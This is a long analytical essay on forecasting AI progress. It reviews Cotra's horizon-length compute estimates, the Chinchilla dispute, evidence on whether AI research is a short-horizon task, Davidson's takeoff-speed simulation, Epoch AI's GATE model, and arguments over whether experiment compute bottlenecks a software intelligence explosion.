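The table below applies Cotra's formula and her 2020 scaling law to several combinations of model size and horizon. The results are illustrative and are not her own forecasts. The larger model, her central case, performs ten times as much computation as the brain, and the smaller one performs the same amount as the brain.

| Effective horizon length | Training FLOP, model at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second | Training FLOP, model at 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second |
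|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 6.5 × 10³⁴ | 10³³ |
| 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 10²⁹ |

Shortening the horizon from 10,000 seconds to 32 divides the training compute required by about 300, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Shortening it to one second instead lowers the requirement by 4 OOMs, which is about a decade at the earlier rate of two and a half years per OOM. The smaller model lowers it by another 1.8 OOMs, so the one-second horizon and the smaller model together lower it by 5.8 OOMs, a factor of roughly 600,000.

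Cotra's estimate fell by less than the extreme case in the table suggests, because she shifted probability towards anchors that require less compute without ruling out those that require more. Some of the reduction may also have little to do with the milestone. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines the idea that a task's horizon predicts the compute needed to learn it. Applied naively, this idea overestimates the compute needed for long tasks, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks, or on easy versions of the long one, and finish with a small amount of training on the real task. For example, someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback in far less than months or years.

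If that is right, the old milestone also requires less compute than Cotra thought. A model that could do any remote job might come from short-horizon training with a little long-horizon training at the end, in which case aiming at AI research would save less compute than the table suggests. The Epoch researcher held these conclusions weakly. Measuring a task's horizon takes careful experiments that even leading laboratories had got wrong, so the researcher recommended keeping a broad range of horizons, as Cotra had done, and perhaps leaning towards the short end.

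### The Chinchilla dispute

A 2022 result seemed to raise the compute requirement. In Cotra's scaling law, the number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language models found that the best use of a given amount of compute is to increase data in proportion to parameters, a power of 1. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* treats Chinchilla as the most careful large-scale measurement of this exponent for language.

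Cotra's scaling law gives the larger model in the table about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two for each of its 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. For a model of the same size, Chinchilla's results suggest 20 to 30 data points per parameter, which is about ten times as much data and raises the training compute required by one order of magnitude. Cotra counted this as a reason for longer timelines.

A commenter found this backwards, arguing that the old recipe still works as well as before, so discovering a better one cannot increase the compute required. Another participant explained that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the forecaster sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, and assumes that the brain is trained about optimally for its size, a larger data requirement makes the forecast date later. If the forecaster fixes a level of performance instead, a more efficient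 recipe makes the date earlier. The first commenter accepted this logic but rejected the assumption, saying that nobody knows that a capable model must be as large as a brain, and that a loose biological comparison should not turn an efficiency gain into a reason to expect a later date.

Others questioned whether the brain is a good guide to model size. An animal cannot easily double its data, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have produced brains that are too large for the data they get, and a smaller artificial network could compensate with more data. One commenter countered that a small model trained for longer can match a large one's present abilities, but that the large one still learns new things faster, and that learning speed is what matters for general intelligence.

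That reply defends brain-sized models well under the old milestone, but it is much weaker under the new one, for which Cotra had already dropped the requirement that the model learn new skills efficiently. On balance, the commenters who saw Chinchilla as a reason for shorter forecasts had the better argument, at least for automated AI research.

A shortage of data is a more serious problem. One commenter cited an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text are suitable for training language models. The larger model in the table would need at least 200 times that, even under Cotra's original law. Public code alone could not make up the difference, so the GPT-N anchor relies on private records, other media such as audio and video, and model-generated text.

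### Is AI research a short-horizon task?

Writing a function and running its tests takes minutes, but it may be months before anyone knows whether a research question was a good choice. Researchers call the ability to choose well "taste". Long projects also accumulate material that a model would have to take in before doing the next piece of work. For a project several months old, *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* lists material including the history of the code, past results, error reports, comments from colleagues and the relevant papers. Each attempt at such a task means processing a great deal of data before getting any feedback, which is how Cotra defined a long horizon.

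Long projects don't necessarily require a long training horizon, though. AI Futures Project observes that people divide large projects into stages, using skills such as planning and organisation that they can learn on smaller ones. Rewarding a model for each good step also shortens the horizon, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, notes that this requires a reliable way to tell whether an unfinished attempt is going well. Tests can do this for a program, but in research, making that judgement is itself a large part of taste.

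Evidence from programming supports Cotra. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. This is METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, not the delay before feedback in training. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, at least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and four more had an attempt that scored above 99%. Rebuilding one of the 25 programs, gotree, cost $100 to $400.

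If AI Futures Project's guess about the mixture is roughly right, such results came from models that had done most of their training on much shorter tasks. The results still required additional compute, however. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives from recent trends that time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

Rebuilding a program is very easy to check, and AI agents do worse on tasks that are not. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes trials of the same setup of cooperating AI agents on both kinds of task. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They could write tests, try something, see what failed and try again, so their frequent bad decisions rarely did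 lasting harm. On a hard AI research task, which was to improve something that experts had already optimised well, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing among them, mostly made small adjustments, and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

The research task was also easy to check, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference. It seems to depend on how far a model can get by making small improvements and on whether the task requires a new idea. Redwood found the models' taste and judgement quite bad in many areas and thought they were improving substantially more slowly than the models' general ability to carry out tasks. There were only a few trials, and several newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the results point to the part of research that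 Cotra's argument covers least well.

Only some of the work at an AI company resembles the software projects. Redwood Research counts fast implementations of a precisely specified design, straightforward internal tools, and cheap experiments on how to prompt a model as similar work. Most machine-learning research at an AI company either takes expensive experiments to evaluate or requires judgement to set up and interpret. Even an improvement to a large training run can be hard to check, because confirming that it works may require another large run.

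Experiments that use a lot of compute cause a further difficulty, because Cotra's formula counts only the computation of the model that is learning. Cotra expected the environment in which the model practises to need much less compute, which is reasonable for a game or a conversation. In AI research, however, the environment includes the training of other networks. Suppose a model needs a million practice attempts, each involving an experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP. The experiments add 10²⁶ FLOP, which is trivial beside even the smallest figure in the table. If each experiment takes 10²⁴ FLOP, a few times what GPT-3 took to train, they add 10³⁰ FLOP, or ten times that figure. Developers therefore have to train models on small experiments and hope that the skill carries over to large ones. Redwood thought this might not be especially hard, but also that using expensive resources better than the best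 human experts would take taste at their level, which seemed at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

AI may not need much research taste to be useful. Redwood thinks that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably if people supplied the ideas. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* agreed that models with short horizons could have a large impact, perhaps even those of early 2026 if developers broadened their training and did a lot of tedious work to apply them. The commenter expected such models to be weak at learning on the job, strong mainly near their training data, and most helpful with tasks that divide easily into parts. Models like these would closely resemble the coding model Cotra described in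 2022.

The large savings in the table are therefore most credible for AI that does the engineering while people choose what to work on. This is a lower bar than automating nearly all of AI research, and under Amdahl's law it speeds up research less. A forecaster whose milestone also requires AI to choose the research questions has less reason to assume a one-second horizon, and should keep considerable weight on horizons of hours or more.

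## Modelling AI that speeds up its own development

AI that does the engineering while people choose the research questions would still speed research up somewhat. Bio Anchors could not represent this, because its rates of progress were fixed. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added this effect in a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson, who like Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, reused her estimates of how much computation training would require.

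Davidson's endpoint is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He uses this instead of the easier milestone Cotra proposed in 2022, and it is at least as demanding as anything in Bio Anchors. Research is automated gradually along the way, so AI that can do a fifth of the research tasks helps to produce AI that can do two fifths, and so on. The simulation calculates how much difference each additional bit of automation makes, so nobody has to decide in advance how much is "enough".

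Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the length of the takeoff, which he defined as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's decision about which pipe to replace. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have actually done it.

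Davidson admitted that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. About half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion pays for labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

### One step of the simulation

Each step starts from the effective compute of the largest training run:

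effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of the training algorithms, with 2020 set at 1. Effective compute rises by a factor of 3.5, or a little over half an OOM, in a year when algorithms become 1.4 times as efficient, a dollar buys 1.25 times as many FLOP as the year before, and the budget doubles.

The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can perform. Davidson counted a task as automated only if there was also enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it. This second condition seldom matters, because on his central estimates there will be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone can train it.

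AI then takes over its share of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. More software research makes algorithms more efficient, more hardware research increases FLOP per dollar, and faster economic growth increases the money available for training. The simulation puts these three new values into the equation, so the next step begins with a larger training run and therefore a larger share of automated tasks.

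Davidson took his rule for turning research into progress from growth economics. Each time cumulative research in a field doubles, the technology doubles r times. The rule allows for ideas becoming harder to find, since each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. For hardware, he estimated r from data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. Cumulative research spending grew by about 5.4% a year and FLOP per dollar by about 28%, so r is about 5.2.

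The software figures in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* are much less reliable. Image-recognition algorithms improved by about 52% a year while research inputs grew by perhaps 20%, which gives an r of 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra's caution about extrapolating from image recognition. He also made r fall towards zero as each technology approaches its physical limits.

### The effective FLOP gap

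The simulation requires an estimate of the training compute needed for each level of ability. Davidson estimated that training AI that could perform 100% of cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is one order of magnitude above the median he took from Bio Anchors for transformative AI, because he thought AGI would be harder to build. For 20% of tasks, his estimate was 10³² FLOP. He called the difference of 4 orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and thought anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude was plausible.

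He interpolated between these two points. If the interpolation is linear, each OOM of effective compute adds 20 percentage points, so the 3.5-fold increase in the example above would take AI from 20% of tasks to about 31%.

Existing systems put an upper limit on the gap. The largest training run in 2022 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 11.5 OOMs short of 10³⁶, and AI could do far less than 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson doubted that a run 300 times larger would reach 20%, which lowers the limit to about 9 OOMs.

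Evidence from language models suggested a gap of about 5 OOMs. GPT-3 had about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them might take two more improvements of that size. Extrapolated test scores also suggested that language models would master some benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do. The gap could be wider still if AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from feedback within seconds but needs feedback over months for the rest.

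Comparisons between brains gave lower figures for the gap. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and under the Chinchilla scaling law a model three times larger needs about ten times the training compute, or 1 OOM. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes 24 such increases, which would add 120 points by what Davidson called heroic extrapolation. That would surely be enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the compute, or 2 OOMs.

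These comparisons are weak evidence because they place all minds on a single scale. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. AI may take over the tasks that suit it long before it can manage the others. The agents Redwood Research tested in early 2026 were uneven in this way, which favours the upper half of Davidson's range.

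On the other side, automating only part of a job is awkward. An AI that writes a presentation from a carefully formatted plan saves little time if a person has to produce the plan in that format. Businesses may be unable to automate many jobs until AI can do nearly all of their parts, in which case the 20% and 100% thresholds would be close together. Businesses usually solve such problems by reorganising their work, but that often takes decades, and Davidson's definition of "readily" allows one year. He weighted these considerations by judgement and arrived at 4 OOMs.

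If the requirement for AGI is held at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap brings AGI sooner. With a gap of 8 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks after a training run of only 10²⁸ FLOP, and it then helps with the remaining work for a long time. With a gap of 1 OOM, AI is little help until a run reaches 10³⁵ FLOP, so researchers do most of the work unaided, and AI then progresses from 20% of tasks to all of them very quickly. Other things being equal, a slower takeoff therefore comes with an earlier AGI. Cotra's case for an easier milestone similarly requires AI to become useful for research well before it can do everything else.

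### Investment after the world "wakes up"

Davidson also had to forecast how much people would invest. He thought AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world's output, while investment in AI hardware and software was then in the tens of billions. He therefore assumed that governments and companies would at some point "wake up" to AI's value and increase their investment as fast as they could. In the simulation, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year.

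| Input | Growth before "wake up" | Growth after "wake up" |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour in software research | 20% a year | 25% a year |
| Human labour and equipment in hardware research | 4% a year | 17% a year |

The world's production of AI chips also speeds up, doubling about every three years. The largest training run uses a rapidly growing share of all existing chips, up to a cap of about a tenth. Davidson based these rates on loose precedents, including the growth of munitions production during the Second World War, American spending on defence and space research after it, and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

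Hardware responds slowly to a sudden rise in annual research spending because, under his rule, progress depends on the total research ever done, which the rise changes only gradually. The growth rate of this total takes about eight years to go from 5% to 10% a year, so FLOP per dollar still doubles only about every three years for some time after "wake up". The quickest early gains come from giving one training run more of the existing chips. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while this reallocation lasts and by about 0.4 OOMs a year afterwards.

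All of this describes what people would do without help from AI. "Wake up" is the crudest part of the model, because Davidson did not try to work out what an investor would gain at each stage. He called his assumptions about investment "hacky".

### How much partial automation adds

Davidson's estimate of the help from AI comes from a standard economic model in which output depends on many tasks. If AI takes over a share x of them, the people who did those tasks move to the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour as before. AI has to raise output on the tasks it has taken over by at least the same factor, because otherwise it would still be worth keeping people on them. Output on every task, and therefore total output, rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x).

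AI can go well beyond matching people, since a company can run a great many copies. How much the extra copies add depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Davidson represented this with a parameter ρ (rho), which is negative when the tasks people still do hold back the whole. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, output rises by:

maximum factor = (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

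His best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum rise in output | Maximum rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same formula applies to research, with the amount of research done in a year in place of economic output. Davidson's minimum speed-up is the largest that Amdahl's law allows. Under that law, once AI does its share of the tasks instantly, doing more of them is worthless, which corresponds to a ρ of minus infinity. Davidson assumed that the extra work has some value. For instance, a laboratory with unlimited programmers could test many more mediocre ideas and would depend a little less on having good ones. The difference is large for Cotra's tenfold acceleration, which takes 90% automation under Amdahl's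 law but 54% at Davidson's maximum.

Davidson's own estimates for the early stages are more modest. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, puts the acceleration of AI research at about 1.3 times when AI has automated 20% of the cognitive tasks involved and about 1.8 times at 40%. These figures are close to the minimum factors of 1.25 and 1.67. The choice of ρ therefore matters little at first but a great deal near the end, when the factor ranges from 10 to 1,000 with 90% of tasks automated. Davidson described his evidence about ρ as only weakly relevant.

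Davidson assumed that a fixed share of tasks depends on physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. This capital is laboratory equipment in hardware research and the computers that run experiments in software research, though the importance of those computers is much disputed. He guessed that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise the world's output only about 6-fold.

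He also assumed that AI needs somewhat less training to do AI research than to do the average job. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40% of those in research. This assumption is the part of the model closest to Cotra's 2022 argument. It speeds up the takeoff because research is already moving faster when the takeoff begins.

In a simplified version of the model, AI becomes a larger influence on software and hardware progress than growth in human effort once it does about a quarter of the cognitive tasks. For spending on training, the threshold is about 45%, because economic output depends more on physical capital. Including the bottlenecks that this version leaves out would raise both figures.

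### How long the gap takes to cross

Davidson worked up to his main result through several calculations.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model with human investment only | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation left out | 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model with best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 2.9 |
| The same simulations, counting only tasks in software and hardware research | 4.3 |

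The toy model divides a gap of 4 orders of magnitude by an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, which gives 8 years. It leaves out some bottlenecks, and when Davidson included them the estimate rose to 12 years. The fair comparison is therefore between 12 years without AI automation and 5 years with it, a speedup of about 2.5 times.

A rough calculation shows where that factor might come from. If the 12 years are spread evenly over the gap, each quarter of it, or 1 OOM, would take three years without AI's help. If AI multiplies the speed of progress by just the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x), the first quarter takes about 2.1 years, the second 1.5, the third 0.9 and the last less than four months, for a total of 4.8 years. The match with the full simulation is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out both the extra copies of AI and the growing difficulty of research, which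 have opposing effects. It still shows that most of the acceleration comes late, since AI saves less than a year in the first quarter of the gap and nearly three in the last.

For the remaining results, Epoch AI coded the model and ran it 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the accompanying website, where readers can enter their own values. The median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth, excluding runs in which AGI had not arrived by 2100.

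The median takeoff is shorter than the best-guess result partly because Davidson rejected any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, since it plainly could not. This removed many combinations of a wide gap with a low requirement for AGI and reduced the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. That alone shortened the takeoff to about four years. The rest of the reduction comes from runs in which research is much easier to automate than other work.

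The takeoff lasts longer, at 4.3 years, when one counts research tasks alone, because the measurement starts earlier, even though these tasks are supposed to be easier. For example, AI might be able to automate 20% of research in year 0 and 20% of the economy in year 2, by which time it does perhaps half of the research. Progress is fast from then on, so AI might finish automating research in the middle of year 4 and the economy only a few months later. Only the count for research includes the two slow years at the beginning. A forecaster estimating how long the automation of AI research itself will take should therefore use the longer figure.

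The training requirement for AGI affects the length of the takeoff more than any other input, followed by the effective FLOP gap. Both are among the least certain numbers in the model. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, or 3.7 for research tasks. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. AI also becomes valuable while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, so companies can enlarge it very quickly. Cotra's formula gives a requirement close to 10³¹ FLOP for a brain-sized language model with feedback every second, so accepting the shorter horizons implies a faster takeoff as well as an earlier one.

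Davidson adjusted the simulation's output to reach his own view, lengthening the takeoff by about 30% for practical delays and adding some probability of a sudden jump in ability. His median takeoff lengths were 3 years for the whole economy and 5 for research. He also expected AI to far surpass human ability less than a year after AGI, because AGI would multiply the labour available for software research by more than ten, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

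These forecasts, like the model's median date of 2043 for full automation, are about what AI could do rather than how much it is used. Davidson expected AI's effects on the economy to be slower if people keep it under control, with perhaps ten years between its actual use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%.

### What the model leaves out

Data is the most serious omission. In the simulation, more computation and better algorithms are enough to produce a more capable model, even without suitable examples or practice environments for it to learn from. Davidson thought this could make his simulated takeoff too slow or too fast, depending on how quickly people can produce them. Part of his analysis would also apply to data, because investment and AI labour can produce it too, but the stock of good data was not doubling every one to three years as computation was.

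He also left out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to work. This is less of a problem for AI research than for medicine or law, because a company can use a new model internally without asking regulators or persuading customers. When AI takes over a task in the simulation, everyone who did it is also immediately fully productive at something else, so the simulated human contribution is probably too high.

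The approach assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. If AGI needs a new kind of method, no such amount exists. Davidson assigned a probability of about 6% to a large discontinuity in progress around the human level, meaning a single jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

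The simulation also leaves out research outside AI. Its AI improves algorithms and chips and produces ordinary goods and services, but it does not speed up medicine or materials science. The omission is surprising because Cotra and Karnofsky had both made automated science central. Davidson judged that including it would make the takeoff faster, though perhaps not by much. Doubling the inputs to research only speeds up a process that takes years to yield results, whereas doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once.

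### Investment as a choice in GATE

Epoch AI later built a larger model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, presented in *GATE* (2025). It keeps effective compute as the measure of progress and Davidson's idea of a FLOP gap. The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly from an initial level with the number of OOMs crossed. For example, if AI starts with 10% of tasks, it can do 55% when it is halfway across the gap. The gap starts where AI first exceeds its initial share, rather than at 20%.

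The main change is that an imaginary planner, rather than a "wake up", determines investment. Each year the planner decides how much of the economy's output to consume and how much to spend on chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to maximise total consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Investment in AI therefore rises when it is worth the cost, so Epoch AI did not need to pick a threshold such as 6% of tasks.

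The cost of adding chips grows faster than the square of the rate at which the planner adds them, because factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment. About 30% of the existing stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year. These costs stop the planner from buying an enormous number of chips at once.

A planner with perfect foresight is still an optimistic model of real investors, who may doubt that AI will be profitable or may be unable to capture all the benefits of their research. Optional settings account for both problems, and Epoch AI expected uncertainty to slow investment and automation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who reviewed the paper, thought it was better than earlier models at representing how money earned from AI automation is invested in more chip factories.

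*GATE* models research more simply than Davidson did. Progress in software and hardware depends on total research spending, and the model does not track whether people or AI do the work. Epoch AI argued that total spending becomes a more suitable measure as AI replaces human researchers, and that users can adjust the returns to research to match their own views. But *GATE* leaves out the direct form of the feedback that Davidson set out to capture, in which a more capable AI does more of the research that produces the next one. In *GATE*, AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer, which leaves more money to spend on it. This is closer to the general automation explosion that Erdil and Barnett expected than to Cotra's chain.

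## Limits from experiment compute and diminishing returns

In the Full Takeoff Model, automated researchers can make algorithms improve many times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how far extra research labour can make up for a fixed stock of computers and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson had little evidence about either in 2023.

### Experiments need computation

A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update thought that computing power limits AI research more than staff does, partly because of recent record results. Cotra had mentioned benchmarks on which AI had improved faster than forecasters expected. The commenter replied that most of the surprise came from two of them, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Researchers had set the records on both by applying fairly simple, mostly unoriginal techniques with an enormous amount of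 compute. Replacing those researchers with AI would not have provided more compute.

The example doesn't quite prove the point, because most of the compute behind a record goes into training the final model, while the objection is about experiment compute, which researchers use to find better methods. But the commenter thought compute was a bottleneck there too, even in many small experiments. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a network will help, so they train networks with and without it and compare the results. Automated researchers also need compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues treat running experiments and running AI workers as separate uses of compute, either of which could limit progress.

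Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examined the objection with a production function, a formula economists use to relate output to inputs:

pace of progress = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both set to 1 today. The halves reflect Davidson's assumption that a little more of either input would currently help about equally. The parameter ρ works as it did in the Full Takeoff Model, except that it now describes how well labour can replace compute instead of how well one task can replace another. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

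Suppose labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If substitution is easy, with a ρ of 0.5, L^ρ is the square root of 100, or 10. The average of 10 and 1 is 5.5, and squaring it gives a pace about 30 times today's. If substitution is hard, with a ρ of −1, L^ρ is 1/100. The average of 0.01 and 1 is 0.505, which gives a pace of 1/0.505, or just under twice today's. In this second case, more labour would hardly help, since the pace can never exceed twice today's.

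| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, and concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency improved tenfold.

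Cotra's tenfold speed-up is impossible if ρ is −0.4. But a 5.7-fold speed-up would still cut her ten-year wait to less than two years, so much of her argument holds even if substitution is fairly hard. The growth of compute is a bigger problem for it. Over ten years, human researchers would also get ten years' worth of additional computers. Automated researchers trying to do the same work in one or two years would lack most of them.

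### Estimates from AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from data on AI companies. It uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting compute, and the amount of compute used for research.

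Whitfill and Wu's method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to wages over the period. A company should respond by using far more compute per employee if it can easily replace labour with compute, but hardly any more if it needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu compared changes in compute per employee with changes in relative prices, assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

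They then tried a second version, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Each such experiment takes more compute as those runs grow. This change lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

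The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. One version uses the price of a FLOP, which was falling, so the growing share suggests that compute was replacing labour. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages, so the same growth suggests that companies needed compute and could not replace it with labour.

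Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledged that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first estimate were correct. The first estimate is also sensitive to the method used to price compute. One alternative calculation gave a σ of 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes.

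In Whitfill and Wu's model, below this threshold, progress in algorithms can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They thought that condition implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

### Ways around a shortage of computation

Davidson's most direct reply was that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software therefore increases both inputs, so neither is fixed.

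This reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest training runs, better algorithms don't help, because the company uses the same algorithms to train a more capable model and the experiments have to keep up with that model. Davidson answered that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over ten years, but algorithmic progress had not slowed.

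A commenter on the post doubted that individual companies had cut back. A company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still run 500 experiments, each at a thousandth of the training run's scale, using half as much compute as the run itself. Davidson thought companies had enlarged their training runs faster than their total compute, but was not confident. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio between the two. Without companies' internal records, the historical argument is inconclusive.

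Smaller experiments would help if their results carried over to large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small networks, as Chan and colleagues point out, and further research might improve the technique. But some of the best ideas look unimpressive at small scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains when training compute is high but relatively small gains when it is low. A company that had tested it only on tiny networks might have rejected it.

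If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can run a thousand times as many on the same hardware, but this is a one-time gain. To keep increasing the number of experiments without more hardware, AI would have to become steadily better at extrapolating from small-scale results, so that the experiments could keep shrinking relative to the models they inform.

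Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better, spend more time designing each one, stop unpromising runs early, and make every part of the code run faster. Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers of the same kind, whereas AI workers may also be cleverer and think faster. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the number of researchers is a poor measure of research labour.

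Some improvements need few large experiments. For example, developers can write software that lets a finished model use tools and check its own work. The production function assumes that the scarcest input limits research progress. But Davidson argued that there are several routes to much better AI and that only one has to work. If some are short of compute, automated researchers can concentrate on the others.

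The history of the field may be the strongest evidence against the view that compute and researchers are poor substitutes. Another commenter on Davidson's post observed that experiment compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while the number of frontier researchers had grown by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, companies should by now have far more compute than their staff can use, and buying more should be nearly worthless, but companies clearly still value more compute. Davidson accepted this as a good argument against the simple formula, but a weaker one against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less.

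Davidson's best guess was that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. The exact value matters little at first, but more as labour grows. With 100 times the labour, the pace is 6 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it is about 20 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times if ρ is 0. At −0.2, Cotra's tenfold speed-up requires about 800 times the labour. A company with thousands of researchers could reach that if its computers could run the equivalent of millions more.

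If Davidson is right, a shortage of compute would probably slow automated research only after it had made a lot of progress. Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without additional hardware. This is much more extreme than Cotra's argument requires.

### When ideas get harder to find

Even with plenty of compute, researchers may use up the easy ideas. Davidson measures how quickly this happens with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. He set r at about 1.25 for software in 2023.

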